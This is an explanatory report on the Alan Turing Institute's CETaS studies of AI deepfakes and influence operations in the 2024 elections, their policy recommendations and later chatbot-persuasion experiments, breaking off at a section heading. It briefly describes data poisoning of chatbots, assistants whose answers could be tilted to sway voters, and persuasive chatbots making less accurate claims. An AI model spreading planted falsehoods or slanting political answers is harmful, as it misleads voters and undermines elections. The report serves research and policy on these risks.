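# CETaS's 2024 reports on AI-enabled election influence operations: findings and recommendations

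## The May 2024 warning before the UK general election

In May, September and November 2024, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published three reports on AI-generated content around that year's UK, European and US elections. Sam Stockwell, a research associate at the centre, led all three. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected an election result in 2024. *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, which Stockwell gave to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, reports that they did find signs of indirect harm, such as voters being unable to tell whether election material was genuine and female politicians' faces appearing in deepfake pornography.

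The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. CETaS's mission is to inform UK security policy, according to a 2023 report from the centre by Janjeva, Harris and colleagues. Its election work is mostly advice to British regulators and ministers. The first report, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election*, was a briefing paper by Stockwell, Megan Hughes, Phil Swatton and Katie Bishop, published before the vote as a warning. The September paper looked back at the UK and European elections, and the November report added the US presidential election and a longer programme of reform.

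An influence operation is an organised attempt by a state or domestic actors to shape what a public believes or does by deceptive means. Analysts often divide one into actors, deceptive behaviour (such as using fake accounts) and content. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) argues that language models could change all three. Because they produce text cheaply, they could let more actors take part, make new tactics possible and allow messages tailored to their audience. False content is called disinformation when people spread it with intent to deceive, and misinformation when they spread it without that intent.

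A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Several deepfakes of British politicians had circulated by the spring of 2024. In October 2023, on the eve of the Labour conference, an audio clip spread in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to abuse staff. PoliticsHome thought the fake was not too hard to spot, but some people believed it. X refused to take such clips down, and some reached 1.5 million views, according to the news site TechInformed. In another fake recording, the London mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to make inflammatory remarks before Remembrance weekend. *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that in January 2024 the communications company Fenimore Harper reported more than 100 Facebook video adverts that impersonated the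 prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and may have reached 400,000 people.

### What UK law covered in 2024

No UK statute dealt specifically with AI in election campaigns, so a candidate depicted in a deepfake had to rely on laws written for other purposes.

The oldest of these is the false-statement offence in section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, *False statements as to candidates*. A person commits an illegal practice by making or publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, before or during an election, in order to affect that candidate's return. It is a defence to have believed the statement on reasonable grounds. ICLR, the law-reporting council, records a case in which an election court found a candidate guilty over leaflets about a rival, which made the election void. The candidate sought judicial review, where a major issue was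 whether the statements concerned the rival's personal conduct or political position. *Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983*, an article by the barristers McCafferty, Zang and Dorfman Mohajer, examines that distinction and asks whether the provision suits the digital age. The offence would probably cover only some deepfakes. A fake clip of a candidate swearing at staff would probably count as a false statement about personal conduct, but one that misrepresents the candidate's pensions policy probably would not. An invented celebrity endorsement contains no false statement about a candidate's character.

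Since November 2023, the Elections Act 2022 has required digital imprints, which are notices on online campaign material that name the promoter and anyone on whose behalf they promote it (Electoral Commission, *New law shows voters who is behind political ads*). A minister told Parliament in a July 2023 statement that the rules apply across the UK, mostly all year round, and wherever in the world the promoter is based (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The rules leave two gaps for AI content. Stockwell points out that they don't require campaigners to disclose that they edited or generated material with AI. Unpaid posts also need an imprint only if they come from parties, candidates, registered campaigners and similar bodies, so a private individual who posts a deepfake without paying to promote it generally doesn't need to include one.

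The National Security Act 2023 added an offence of foreign interference, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It covers, among other things, misrepresentation for a foreign power, or to benefit one, with the aim of interfering in UK political processes. The offence could apply to people who pose as British voters on behalf of a foreign intelligence service, but not to a British voter who fakes a clip for their own purposes.

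The Online Safety Act 2023 made foreign interference a priority offence that platforms must guard against, and created a separate offence of knowingly sending false information with intent to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. But platforms had no general duty to act on lawful political falsehoods aimed at adults, and the duties on illegal content came into force only in March 2025, eight months after the election. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and regulates political finance, has no legal power over the content of campaign material beyond the imprint. In a pre-election notice reposted by the website Ekklesia, the Commission said that no other UK organisation has this power either.

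### The threats and their timing

Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton and Bishop published their paper on 29 May 2024, a week after Sunak called the election. Parliament dissolved on 30 May, so no new legislation could be passed before polling day on 4 July.

CETaS sorted the threats by target, according to TechInformed. Campaign threats, such as fabricated endorsements, target how voters behave or what they think of a candidate or issue. Information threats target the wider supply of news and facts, so that voters become confused and lose confidence in the outcome. Infrastructure threats target the systems and people that run the election. In this last group, AI mostly assists older crimes, such as sending phishing emails to election officials or "hack and leak" operations, in which attackers steal documents and publish them. The grouping is useful because the threats need different remedies. Labelling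 deepfakes, for example, does not protect an official who opens a malicious email.

The paper also included a timeline, based on recent elections and academic literature, that matched each threat to a period in which someone could still act on it. Horton (2024), in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*, gives examples from each stage. In the months, weeks and hours before the vote, an AI-made message might falsely announce that a candidate had withdrawn. During polling, fake material might confuse people about how, where or when to vote. In the United States, a robocall in a fake version of President Biden's voice had already told people to skip the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. After the polls closed, the most likely threats were fake announcements of a winner before the official result, and deepfakes or bots alleging fraud.

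Parties have less time to respond to fake content as polling day approaches. A party can rebut a fake announcement that its candidate has withdrawn if it appears three weeks before the vote, but has only a few hours to do so if it appears that morning. Fake videos of electoral fraud appear after people have voted, so any damage is to the losing side's willingness to accept the count.

### 19 elections out of 112

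The most widely repeated figure from the May paper was that 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%, showed AI-enabled interference. Many readers took this as the share of recent elections with AI interference. Government Technology, an American trade outlet, published a piece describing more than 100 elections "held since 2023". *AI & The General Election Campaign*, from the British marketing agency JDR Group, made a larger error by placing all 112 elections in the UK.

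The denominator of 112 elections included some that had not yet been held when the researchers counted them. In *Ticking Time Bomb*, Stockwell and CETaS director Alexander Babuta (2024) described the elections as "taking place since January 2023 or forthcoming in 2024". This wording matches the account Horton gave on the day of publication and is preferable to the shorter versions.

Neither article divides the 112 elections into past and future ones, but the 17% figure fairly clearly understates the rate for completed elections. If, for example, 90 had already taken place and all 19 cases fell among them, the rate would be 21%. With 70 completed, it would be 27%. These calculations are imperfect because interference can start long before polling day. The fake Starmer and Khan recordings predated the UK election by months. After the vote, CETaS referred in The Strategist's *AI disinformation*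 (2024) to its earlier findings on "18 other elections", which suggests that the UK was the nineteenth and that at least one election on the list of cases was still to come in May. The 17% is therefore best read as a minimum, because it is the share of these 112 elections in which researchers had found a case by the spring of 2024, with a good part of the year left.

The number also doesn't measure scale. A yes-or-no count gives an election with one fake clip the same weight as one with a sustained campaign, and it includes an election only if somebody noticed and wrote up a fake. The later reports counted individual viral cases instead, which is a better measure.

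The researchers based their claim that AI had not changed results on a comparison between election outcomes and what opinion polls had led people to expect. Stockwell told the International Bar Association's magazine that polls in Argentina, Poland and Slovakia showed no major drop in support after deepfakes went viral (Green, 2024, *Technology*). This is decent evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one, because polls carry errors of a few points and a smaller shift can decide a close race. The method also works badly for fakes released in the last days of a campaign, when few polls remain to be taken. According to the timeline, these fakes are the hardest to answer.

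Stockwell and colleagues based their warning on confusion over what was real, deepfakes that stirred up hatred against politicians and threatened their safety, and politicians who might exploit AI disinformation for their own gain. They did not base it on evidence that AI had changed any election result. They also thought that, although examples of misuse were scarce, heavy press coverage of each one made the public more anxious than the facts warranted. That point is in some tension with the paper's call for regulators to act quickly, and they seem to have been aware of this; Stockwell and Babuta cautioned against overplaying the idea that elections were no longer secure.

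### The recommendations and the five weeks before the vote

There was no time for legislation, so for the election the paper proposed only measures that existing bodies could take under existing powers or by requesting voluntary cooperation. Horton gives the fullest list of these proposals, which had mixed success in the 36 days between publication and polling.

CETaS's recommendation on voter information came closest to being adopted. CETaS wanted the Electoral Commission to tell voters how to watch for AI-based deception, such as false claims about the time and place of voting. In June the Commission published advice on thinking critically about campaign material, and promised to correct false information about the voting process rapidly and in public. Ofcom, the communications regulator, joined the Commission and the social enterprise Shout Out UK in a campaign called "Dismiss", which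 taught first-time and younger voters to recognise disinformation tactics. Ofcom announced the campaign on 19 June in *Helping to dismiss disinformation around the General Election* (2024). Nearly 29 million people voted in the election, but the Commission's advice drew just over 26,000 views during the campaign, the Commission told a Commons committee that December.

CETaS also asked for clear labels on AI-generated campaign material. The Electoral Commission's June notice similarly told campaigners that they were responsible for not misleading voters, and that anyone using generative AI should make that clear to the people who see the result. This should not be credited to CETaS, because an MP answering for the Commission had told the Commons some weeks before the paper appeared that it expected campaigners to label AI-generated material clearly, according to the record on Parallel Parliament.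 Parties that ignored the request broke no rule and faced no penalty.

CETaS proposed that the Defending Democracy Taskforce, a cross-government group on threats to elections and politicians, and the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit, which coordinates election security, run exercises with local election officials, media outlets and social media companies. The exercises would simulate a deepfake of a candidate, or an AI-driven attempt to keep people from voting, so that everyone knew whom to call. CETaS also proposed that the Taskforce keep a live repository of AI-generated material from recent and upcoming elections, and use its trends to plan public information campaigns. It is unclear whether either happened before the election on 4 July, and work of this kind often goes unannounced.

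The government did publish guidance for candidates and officials, apparently on 5 June, the date JDR Group gives. The March 2025 version of *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* covers some of what an exercise would have rehearsed. It advises candidates to report a fake to the platform and their party, and to think before replying, because a reply can spread the fake further. It tells election officials to report deepfake incidents to the local returning officer, who brings in the Electoral Commission and the police. A written procedure is cheaper than an exercise, but it does not test whether platforms respond to reports.

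The Commission, Ofcom and the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which regulates most British newspapers, were to issue joint guidance for journalists on reporting content that is, or is alleged to be, AI-generated. Polling day was a particular concern because Ofcom's rules require broadcasters to stop discussing and analysing election issues once the polls open. A fake released that morning could spread online for hours with little scrutiny on air. It is also unclear whether the three bodies produced any guidance in time.

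CETaS wanted the two regulators to back party guidelines and voluntary agreements on AI. An open letter from the think tank Demos, whose signatories included the fact-checking charity Full Fact, had already called on the parties to make a similar joint commitment, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge repeated the call the day after Sunak announced the election. The Electoral Reform Society's *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference* sets out the terms: parties would not produce materially misleading AI content or amplify other people's fakes, would label AI-made audio and video, and would give their staff and volunteers clear rules. Kotecha (2024), head of policy at the Open Data Institute, thought the Commission should formally adopt and oversee the Demos commitment, but wrote that it was too late for this election.

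The regulators declined to take on the proposal. Ofcom told Green that it would consider the recommendations carefully but that the conduct of political parties fell outside its remit. The Commission replied that regulating the content of campaign material would require a new legal framework. That was true, but CETaS had asked for ground rules that parties could sign voluntarily, which need no new law. Stockwell cited the example of the Irish Electoral Commission, which had published a voluntary framework before Ireland's local elections in June. The precedent was imperfect because the Irish framework was for online platforms and search engines, not political parties.

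## What the researchers found in the 2024 elections, and whether it has held

CETaS published its first count of individual cases in September 2024, two months after the UK vote. Its researchers reviewed public reports and news coverage of AI misuse around the UK general election, the European Parliament elections and the French snap election. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) dates the analysis to June and July 2024, while other accounts date it from May to August. The researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. A viral case is one piece or campaign of AI-made deceptive content that spread widely, so a single fake clip and a long run of fake articles each count once.

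### The UK cases

Most of the misleading AI content that went viral in the UK came from members of the public, according to the CETaS article in The Strategist. It included deepfakes in which candidates seemed to make controversial statements. A network of X accounts spread such smears about Labour's Wes Streeting, among others, according to a BBC report cited in Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*. Many of the people behind the fakes said they were joking or trolling, and others may have wanted to help their party. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the researchers worried some voters would mistake realistic parodies for fact.

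Foreign operations also used AI, but not very well. The people running CopyCop, an operation with strong links to the Russian-affiliated network Doppelganger, had chatbots rewrite real news stories to weaken British support for military aid to Ukraine. They left their prompts in many of the published articles, and the articles attracted little engagement. Some Russian media influencers still shared the material with tens of thousands of users, often hiding its source. Separately, Facebook pages linked to the Russian government posted xenophobic AI-generated images. Most of the bot activity CETaS examined consisted of automated accounts posting thousands of fake comments to make a position look popular, which didn't require generative AI.

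Some people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said the clips distressed them. Stockwell fears that more of this would make women less willing to stand for office. CETaS also saw spikes in online harassment of people the fakes targeted. These harms can occur even if no voter believes the fake, so a finding about election results has little bearing on them.

One of the UK incidents involved a false rumour but no deepfake. Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate, had a profile picture that looked AI-edited, and a rumour spread that the candidacy was fake. Matlock, who was real, received online abuse. Stockwell blames exaggerated talk about AI threats for creating an environment where such theories thrive. The evidence to Parliament also lists some benign uses of AI. Fact-checkers used it to sort politicians' claims by urgency, and one candidate campaigned through a chatbot,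 "AI Steve", that recorded voters' questions and generated policy proposals with help from volunteers.

### The US presidential election

The November report found far more viral AI disinformation in the US campaign than in the elections earlier that year, though the researchers still called the volume "relatively moderate". Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, by an Australian law firm, sets out the six types of misuse that CETaS identified:

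- Smears of candidates, the most common type. In one video, Vice President Kamala Harris seemed to make derogatory comments about Donald Trump.
- Bots that targeted voters, mostly with signs of foreign interference. Russian-linked bots spread misinformation about the war in Ukraine. Chinese-linked ones amplified conspiracy theories about the attempts to assassinate Trump, and ran polls on campaign issues that harvested demographic information about voters.
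- Real events that people dismissed as AI fakes. Some users claimed that President Biden's televised address on leaving the race was fake because his skin colour looked unnatural.
- Parodies that other users reposted without the label.
- Fake American news sources, which networks affiliated with Russia and Iran used to spread disinformation on campaign issues. Some had actors as presenters and others had AI-generated faces and voices.
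- Invented celebrity endorsements, such as one of Trump by Taylor Swift, which seem to have come mainly from Americans.

CETaS also commissioned data tracking three of the best-known deepfakes. These data are better evidence than the case counts because they show who spread the material and when.

One of the three was a parody of a Harris campaign video, in which a voice imitating Harris calls Biden senile and admits to not knowing "the first thing about running the country". Elon Musk reposted it with only a laughing emoji to suggest it was a joke, and later said it was satire, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily. The video reached its peak after his repost. The ten most influential users who shared it were all prominent right-leaning Americans with a record of sharing misleading content, and none showed signs of being a bot.

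Another was an altered image from the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life, in which a Secret Service agent seems to smirk. Manipulated pictures of the scene were on X within 41 minutes of the shooting, according to *41 Minutes* by Colman, who runs a company that sells deepfake detection. Of the ten most influential accounts that amplified the altered image, three belonged to US news providers and one to a fact-checking organisation. These four clearly reported the image as fake, but they also showed it to people who might not otherwise have seen it, which is partly why CETaS later asked for new press guidance. The tracking shows that the image reached more people, but not that more people believed it. People who see a fake in an article debunking it may respond differently from people who see it in a partisan's feed.

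Gilbert + Tobin contrast the tracking with a survey in which 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. The figure seems to come from the security company McAfee, but FOX 10 Phoenix's *Nearly 50% of voters say deepfakes had some influence on election decision* (2024) reports that 63% of people said they had seen a political deepfake in the past 60 days, and 48% of those people said it had some influence on their vote. That would be about 30% of everyone asked. The survey is also weak evidence of persuasion, because respondents had to judge for themselves what was a deepfake, and "some influence" could mean feeling surer about a candidate they already supported.

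### From few cases to no measurable effect

Stockwell gives two main reasons why AI-generated falsehoods did not meaningfully affect election results in 2024. There was little of this content compared with other misleading material, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. And people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so the fakes reinforced partisan divisions rather than swaying undecided voters.

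In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) collected several other counts that support the claim about volume. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during the 2024 elections. Logically Facts put the share at 1.35% of its 1,695 fact-checks, and the News Literacy Project at about 6% of its US examples. But these figures, like CETaS's own counts, include only the fakes that somebody noticed, so the most convincing ones are the most likely to be missing.

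A count based on news reports also misses much of what people send each other privately. The best evidence on private messages comes from India, where Garimella and Chauchard analysed 2 million WhatsApp messages. Of the 1,858 that went viral, fewer than two dozen, or about 1%, contained AI-generated content. This is only one country, but it makes it less plausible that large numbers of AI fakes went unnoticed in private chats.

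The claim about audiences has weaker support. The tracking data cover the ten most influential accounts behind a fake, and their politics are little guide to those of the millions who saw it. Reinforcement can also do harm, since a fake that only makes one side angrier could still bring more of that side out to vote. Poynter (2024) quotes a researcher, Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring "partisan animus" and cementing misleading views of candidates. In the same article, Bruce Schneier of Harvard says that AI did not drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

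Polls can miss small shifts in votes. For example, if a fake reached one voter in ten and persuaded 2% of them to switch from one candidate to the other, 0.2% of all voters would switch and the margin would move by 0.4 points. Measuring effects of this size takes very large experiments. Simon and Altay describe one in which researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, and found only small differences in turnout. CETaS had no comparable experiment on deepfakes, and researchers outside the platforms could hardly have run one. In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) argues that these researchers urgently need better access to platform data.

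CETaS's wording, "no conclusive evidence", is therefore about right. The data don't support the headlines that presented this as proof of no effect.

Local races are a bigger gap in the evidence. Stockwell considers them more vulnerable than national ones, because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers and security officials are watching. The US study found AI-generated misinformation about candidates further down the ballot, including at local level. But CETaS counted cases from news reports, and fakes in local races go unreported because those races get less scrutiny.

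The reports emphasise damage to trust more than their evidence supports. CETaS observed social media users who were unsure whether election material was authentic, but this doesn't show how many people were confused or whether they trusted elections less afterwards. A separate study of the European Parliament elections, covered in ANSA's *EP poll not deepfake armageddon some media predicted* (2024), raised a similar worry that voters would come to doubt all campaign communications. It cited the far-right Identity and Democracy group, which used generative AI in its campaigns despite a code of conduct. A slow loss of trust is plausible, but showing it would take surveys of the same people over several years.

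### The case that the danger was overestimated

In a May 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of respondents thought deepfake videos of politicians were likely to have a fair amount or a great deal of impact on the UK election, according to UK Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn't*. Simon and Altay think such fears were mistaken from the start, for reasons that would still apply if AI content became more common.

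Their central point is that false content has no effect unless people pay attention to it. Attention is scarce during a campaign, and the internet already held more misinformation than people wanted to read. Demand limits its spread, and comes mostly from a small group who look for claims that suit their views. Making false content cheaper to produce changes little for them. Improving its quality also makes little difference, because a photo with a false caption is already effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reaches a similar conclusion. According to Simon and Altay's summary of that analysis, half of the AI uses weren't deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to replicate without AI.

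They add that persuading large numbers of voters is hard by any method. A review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. They argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in the polls, even with imperfect data. They concede that current evidence "does not exclude more subtle forms of AI influence".

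This argument is persuasive about deepfakes and fake articles in 2024. It is less persuasive as a forecast, because much of it draws on research into adverts and other one-way messages, whereas a chatbot can answer a voter's objections.

### What chatbots can do in experiments

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reports experiments on conversations of this kind during real campaigns. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Harris or Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris version had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. Roughly a third of the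 effect remained more than a month later, according to a reader's summary of the paper. The scale measures preference, so a voter can move 4 points without changing their vote.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a larger study, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a chat, and the researchers compared them with a control group whom no model had tried to persuade. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear in 2024, added less than a point. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but it also made the claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information,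 compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

Stockwell attributed the weak effect of deepfakes to their reaching people who already agreed with the message. These chatbots, however, had their largest effects on people who did not already agree, so his explanation may be correct for 2024 and still offer little reassurance about chatbots.

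Chatbots have since out-persuaded skilled people as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its advantage vanished when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that it persuades more by giving more information. But five to ten months later, the effect of an AI conversation had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

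Not every experiment has found chatbots more persuasive than people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration with a video of a human advocate. Among 5,198 participants, it found no distinguishable difference in persuasion, either immediately or five weeks later. Campaigns can show a video to millions of people who did not ask for it, whereas a chatbot can only reach people willing to talk to it.

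The main obstacle to applying the laboratory results to elections is that few undecided voters will sit through a political argument with a campaign's bot. Hackenburg's participants were paid volunteers, and in the 2026 study they chatted for a median of 14 minutes. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). AI is more likely to influence voters through the general-purpose assistants they already consult, if a developer or someone else has tilted the answers. The experiments don't contradict Simon and Altay on 2024, but they make it unwise to assume that AI persuasion will stay weak once people turn to chatbots for political information.

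### Elections since 2024

Stockwell returned to the subject in November 2025, in a year with more than 100 national elections. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes threats that had been marginal or absent in the earlier reports. Criminals were using AI for financial scams around elections, other actors were trying to manipulate results by reducing turnout, and disinformation had become sophisticated enough to make debunking harder. Some political parties were making matters worse, as were data-poisoning attacks, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat to users. The analysis adds new kinds of misuse but does not overturn the 2024 finding about election results.

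In the days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race, a case CETaS had anticipated in its May 2024 timeline. Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide* mentions more than one fake Connolly video before polling day, and AI CERTs, a training company, describes a fabricated broadcast from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, which claimed that the election was off. Connolly still won, but her win was comfortable, so it is a poor test of whether such a video loses a candidate votes.

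*Irish presidential election 2025*, a report by ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, documented 172 instances of political misinformation and disinformation. ISD separately identified 43 election-related posts with AI-generated media. Only 14% of them, or about six, were labelled as AI-generated, eighteen months after CETaS had asked for clear labels on AI-generated campaign material. The 43 posts can't be compared with CETaS's 16 UK cases, because ISD counted posts and CETaS counted only cases that went viral.

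One voter in five used an AI service to find out about the English council and devolved elections of May 2026, according to Demos research reported in LocalGov (Lepper, 2026). When Demos tested AI tools on a single day before the Scottish election, more than a third of the answers contained factual errors, including a wrong election date and bad advice on voter ID. Such errors could keep someone from voting even if nobody intended them, and a count of viral deepfakes would not include them.

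## The November 2024 recommendations, measure by measure

CETaS published its third report, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections*, in November 2024. The next UK general election was years away, so Stockwell and five colleagues could propose new laws as well as the voluntary steps they had asked for in May. They thought the damage to trust and candidates justified action. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* quotes their warning that "complacency must not creep into government decision-making".

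The report sorts its measures into four areas, according to when they affect deceptive content: curtailing generation (making it harder or riskier to produce), constraining dissemination (slowing its spread), counteracting engagement (changing how people respond when they see it) and empowering society (helping researchers, regulators and the public to expose it). In evidence to Parliament, Stockwell said that the threats go beyond AI and official campaign periods, and that the four areas break the problem into parts that different sectors can manage. Most of the measures would work just as well against deceptive content made without AI, such as a real photo with a false caption.

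An invented example shows what each stage involves. Suppose that four days before a general election, a supporter of a rival party fakes a video in which a parliamentary candidate, Jane Ellis, promises to vote to close the local hospital. The supporter posts it on X, bots repost it thousands of times, and a newspaper runs a story about it. Members of the public, bots and news outlets all helped to spread fakes in 2024.

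### Curtailing generation: a review of the law

Prosecutors would struggle to charge the maker of the Ellis video, because a vote on a hospital is probably a matter of policy, which the false-statement offence doesn't cover. Ellis could sue for defamation if the video did serious harm to her reputation, but a court is unlikely to decide the case in four days.

Stockwell told MPs that nobody had established whether electoral law, much of which predates AI, covers these threats. CETaS therefore asked the Ministry of Justice to review whether existing laws are enough to deter such threats or need reform. The review would also include defamation and privacy law, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*.

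Gilbert + Tobin describe a stronger proposal that would extend the false-statement offence to disinformation more broadly, including claims about a party's policies. But Stockwell, who led the report, wrote an article about it that refers only to a review, as does the evidence to MPs. So the formal recommendation was very probably a review, and the extension may have been one of the reforms that CETaS wanted the ministry to consider.

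An extension would be much more contentious than a review. Parties spend most of a campaign arguing about what their rivals' policies would do, and courts would have to separate false statements of fact from pessimistic forecasts. The Institute for Constitutional and Democratic Research, which supports a wider offence of political deception in Wales, argues in evidence to the Welsh Parliament that such measures make elections freer, rather than restricting them, by protecting citizens from misleading information.

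Two campaign groups made broader objections to a separate parliamentary inquiry on social media. Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) criticises official definitions of disinformation as expansive and subjective. The Free Speech Union thinks the inquiry's questions assumed far more harm from misinformation than anyone has demonstrated. The second objection has some force against a new speech offence, since CETaS itself found no conclusive evidence of an effect on election results. Satire also complicates such an offence, because many of the people behind the UK fakes said they were joking.

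According to Gilbert + Tobin, CETaS was also cautious about the effect on free speech of broad bans on deepfakes, such as those in Singapore, South Korea and Brazil. A narrower offence of passing off a fabricated recording as genuine would be a better subject for the review. It would cover the Ellis video but not exaggerated leaflets or obvious parody. It would do little to deter people who post anonymously or from abroad.

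### Curtailing generation: provenance records

A provenance record is information embedded in a file that shows who made or edited the file and how. In C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera or editing program computes a digital fingerprint of the file, lists the edits, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Other software can then check the signature, and if someone has altered the file since, the fingerprint no longer matches. CETaS proposed provenance records, though some press accounts describe the proposal as watermarking. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself. It is usually harder to remove than a provenance record and carries less information.

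CETaS wanted the government and other sectors to embed provenance records automatically in the digital content they produce. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the proposal was modelled on rules that the US Office of Management and Budget was due to issue. The records would help people confirm that a real announcement, such as one about polling stations, came from the body it names, without relying on cooperation from anyone who makes fakes.

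CETaS also recommended that ministers amend section 54 of the Elections Act 2022 to require digitally edited campaign adverts to carry a record of how they were edited and by whom. The existing digital imprint identifies the promoter but doesn't show whether the footage is real.

Deceivers such as the maker of the Ellis video won't add provenance records, so only honest campaigns would do the extra work. A missing record becomes suspicious only once nearly all genuine material has one. Even honest records often get lost, because many platforms strip embedded information when they process an upload, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. A valid record also can't show that a video is truthful, since a party could sign an advert that quotes an opponent misleadingly.

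The amendment's scope is also a problem. Stockwell objected that current law requires no disclosure even of edits made with basic software, which suggests that the amendment would cover almost every advert. Voters would then have to open the record to distinguish a colour correction from an invented speech. Ofcom's *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025) has since examined these tools alongside watermarks, AI labels and notes that add context to a post. MLex's *Deepfake detection needs mix of measures, platforms told in UK watchdog report* (2025) reports that Ofcom found no single tool sufficient and warned against leaving users to detect deepfakes themselves. The broadcasting trade site IBC reports that 85% of adults in an Ofcom survey wanted platforms to attach visible labels to AI content, but only 34% had ever seen one.

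Stockwell later put more of the burden on platforms, proposing in the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that they clearly label content with its origin and creator at the point of upload. Stripping the embedded record would then do less harm, because users would no longer need it. But if a file arrives without a record, the platform has to trust the uploader or use a detector. Labels also need to stay with the content. ISD's *Platforms fail to label and remove AI generated and manipulated election content* describes an AI-generated image of a Harris rally from an X account that identified itself as a parody in its profile but not in the post, so anyone who saw only the post would have missed the disclosure.

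### Constraining dissemination

Platforms and regulators may use deepfake detectors to check videos posted online. CETaS recommended that the government coordinate shared benchmark tests so that buyers can compare these tools. Full Fact (2024) also called for more openness about how accurate the detectors are.

A single accuracy score would be misleading, because genuine posts vastly outnumber fakes. Stockwell told the housing committee that an Electoral Commission pilot during the May 2026 elections analysed 900,000 posts and found ten that were concerning. At that scale, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine posts would raise about 9,000 false alarms. The Electoral Commission has a human analyst review every potential deepfake before it acts, so false alarms take up time when a campaign has none to spare. A good benchmark would report false alarms separately and add fakes from new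 AI models as they appear.

CETaS also proposed an Ofcom code of conduct on online disinformation. As the minister Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Elections*, the Online Safety Act covers election disinformation only where it amounts to a criminal offence. The Ellis video may well be lawful, and a code could set out what platforms should do about such material. But without new legislation, a code on lawful content would probably be voluntary, and platforms that profit from the attention this content attracts would have little reason to follow it. CETaS also asked the Electoral Commission to expand its guidance to parties on using AI in campaigns, but that guidance would not reach a supporter acting alone.

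The most original proposal in this group was to cut off the income of people who run bots. In one campaign CETaS examined, the operators used AI-enhanced software to create fake profiles on X that could write posts and like, repost and comment on each other's posts. Deleting such accounts achieves little if the operators can make more in minutes. CETaS therefore wanted to target the operators themselves, with an approach modelled on the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, according to Gilbert + Tobin. Platforms would agree on a list of behaviours typical of disinformation operators, stop those operators from earning money, and report on what they had done.

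Later evidence supports cutting off operators' income, at least for some of them. Marianna Spring, a BBC correspondent, told the housing committee about convincing AI videos on British politics whose makers lived in countries such as Sri Lanka and Vietnam. Some just wanted to make money from views, and accounts about six months old were getting millions of views for a single post. Losing that income should discourage these people, but not a state-funded operation such as CopyCop or a partisan who wants Ellis to lose.

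### Counteracting engagement

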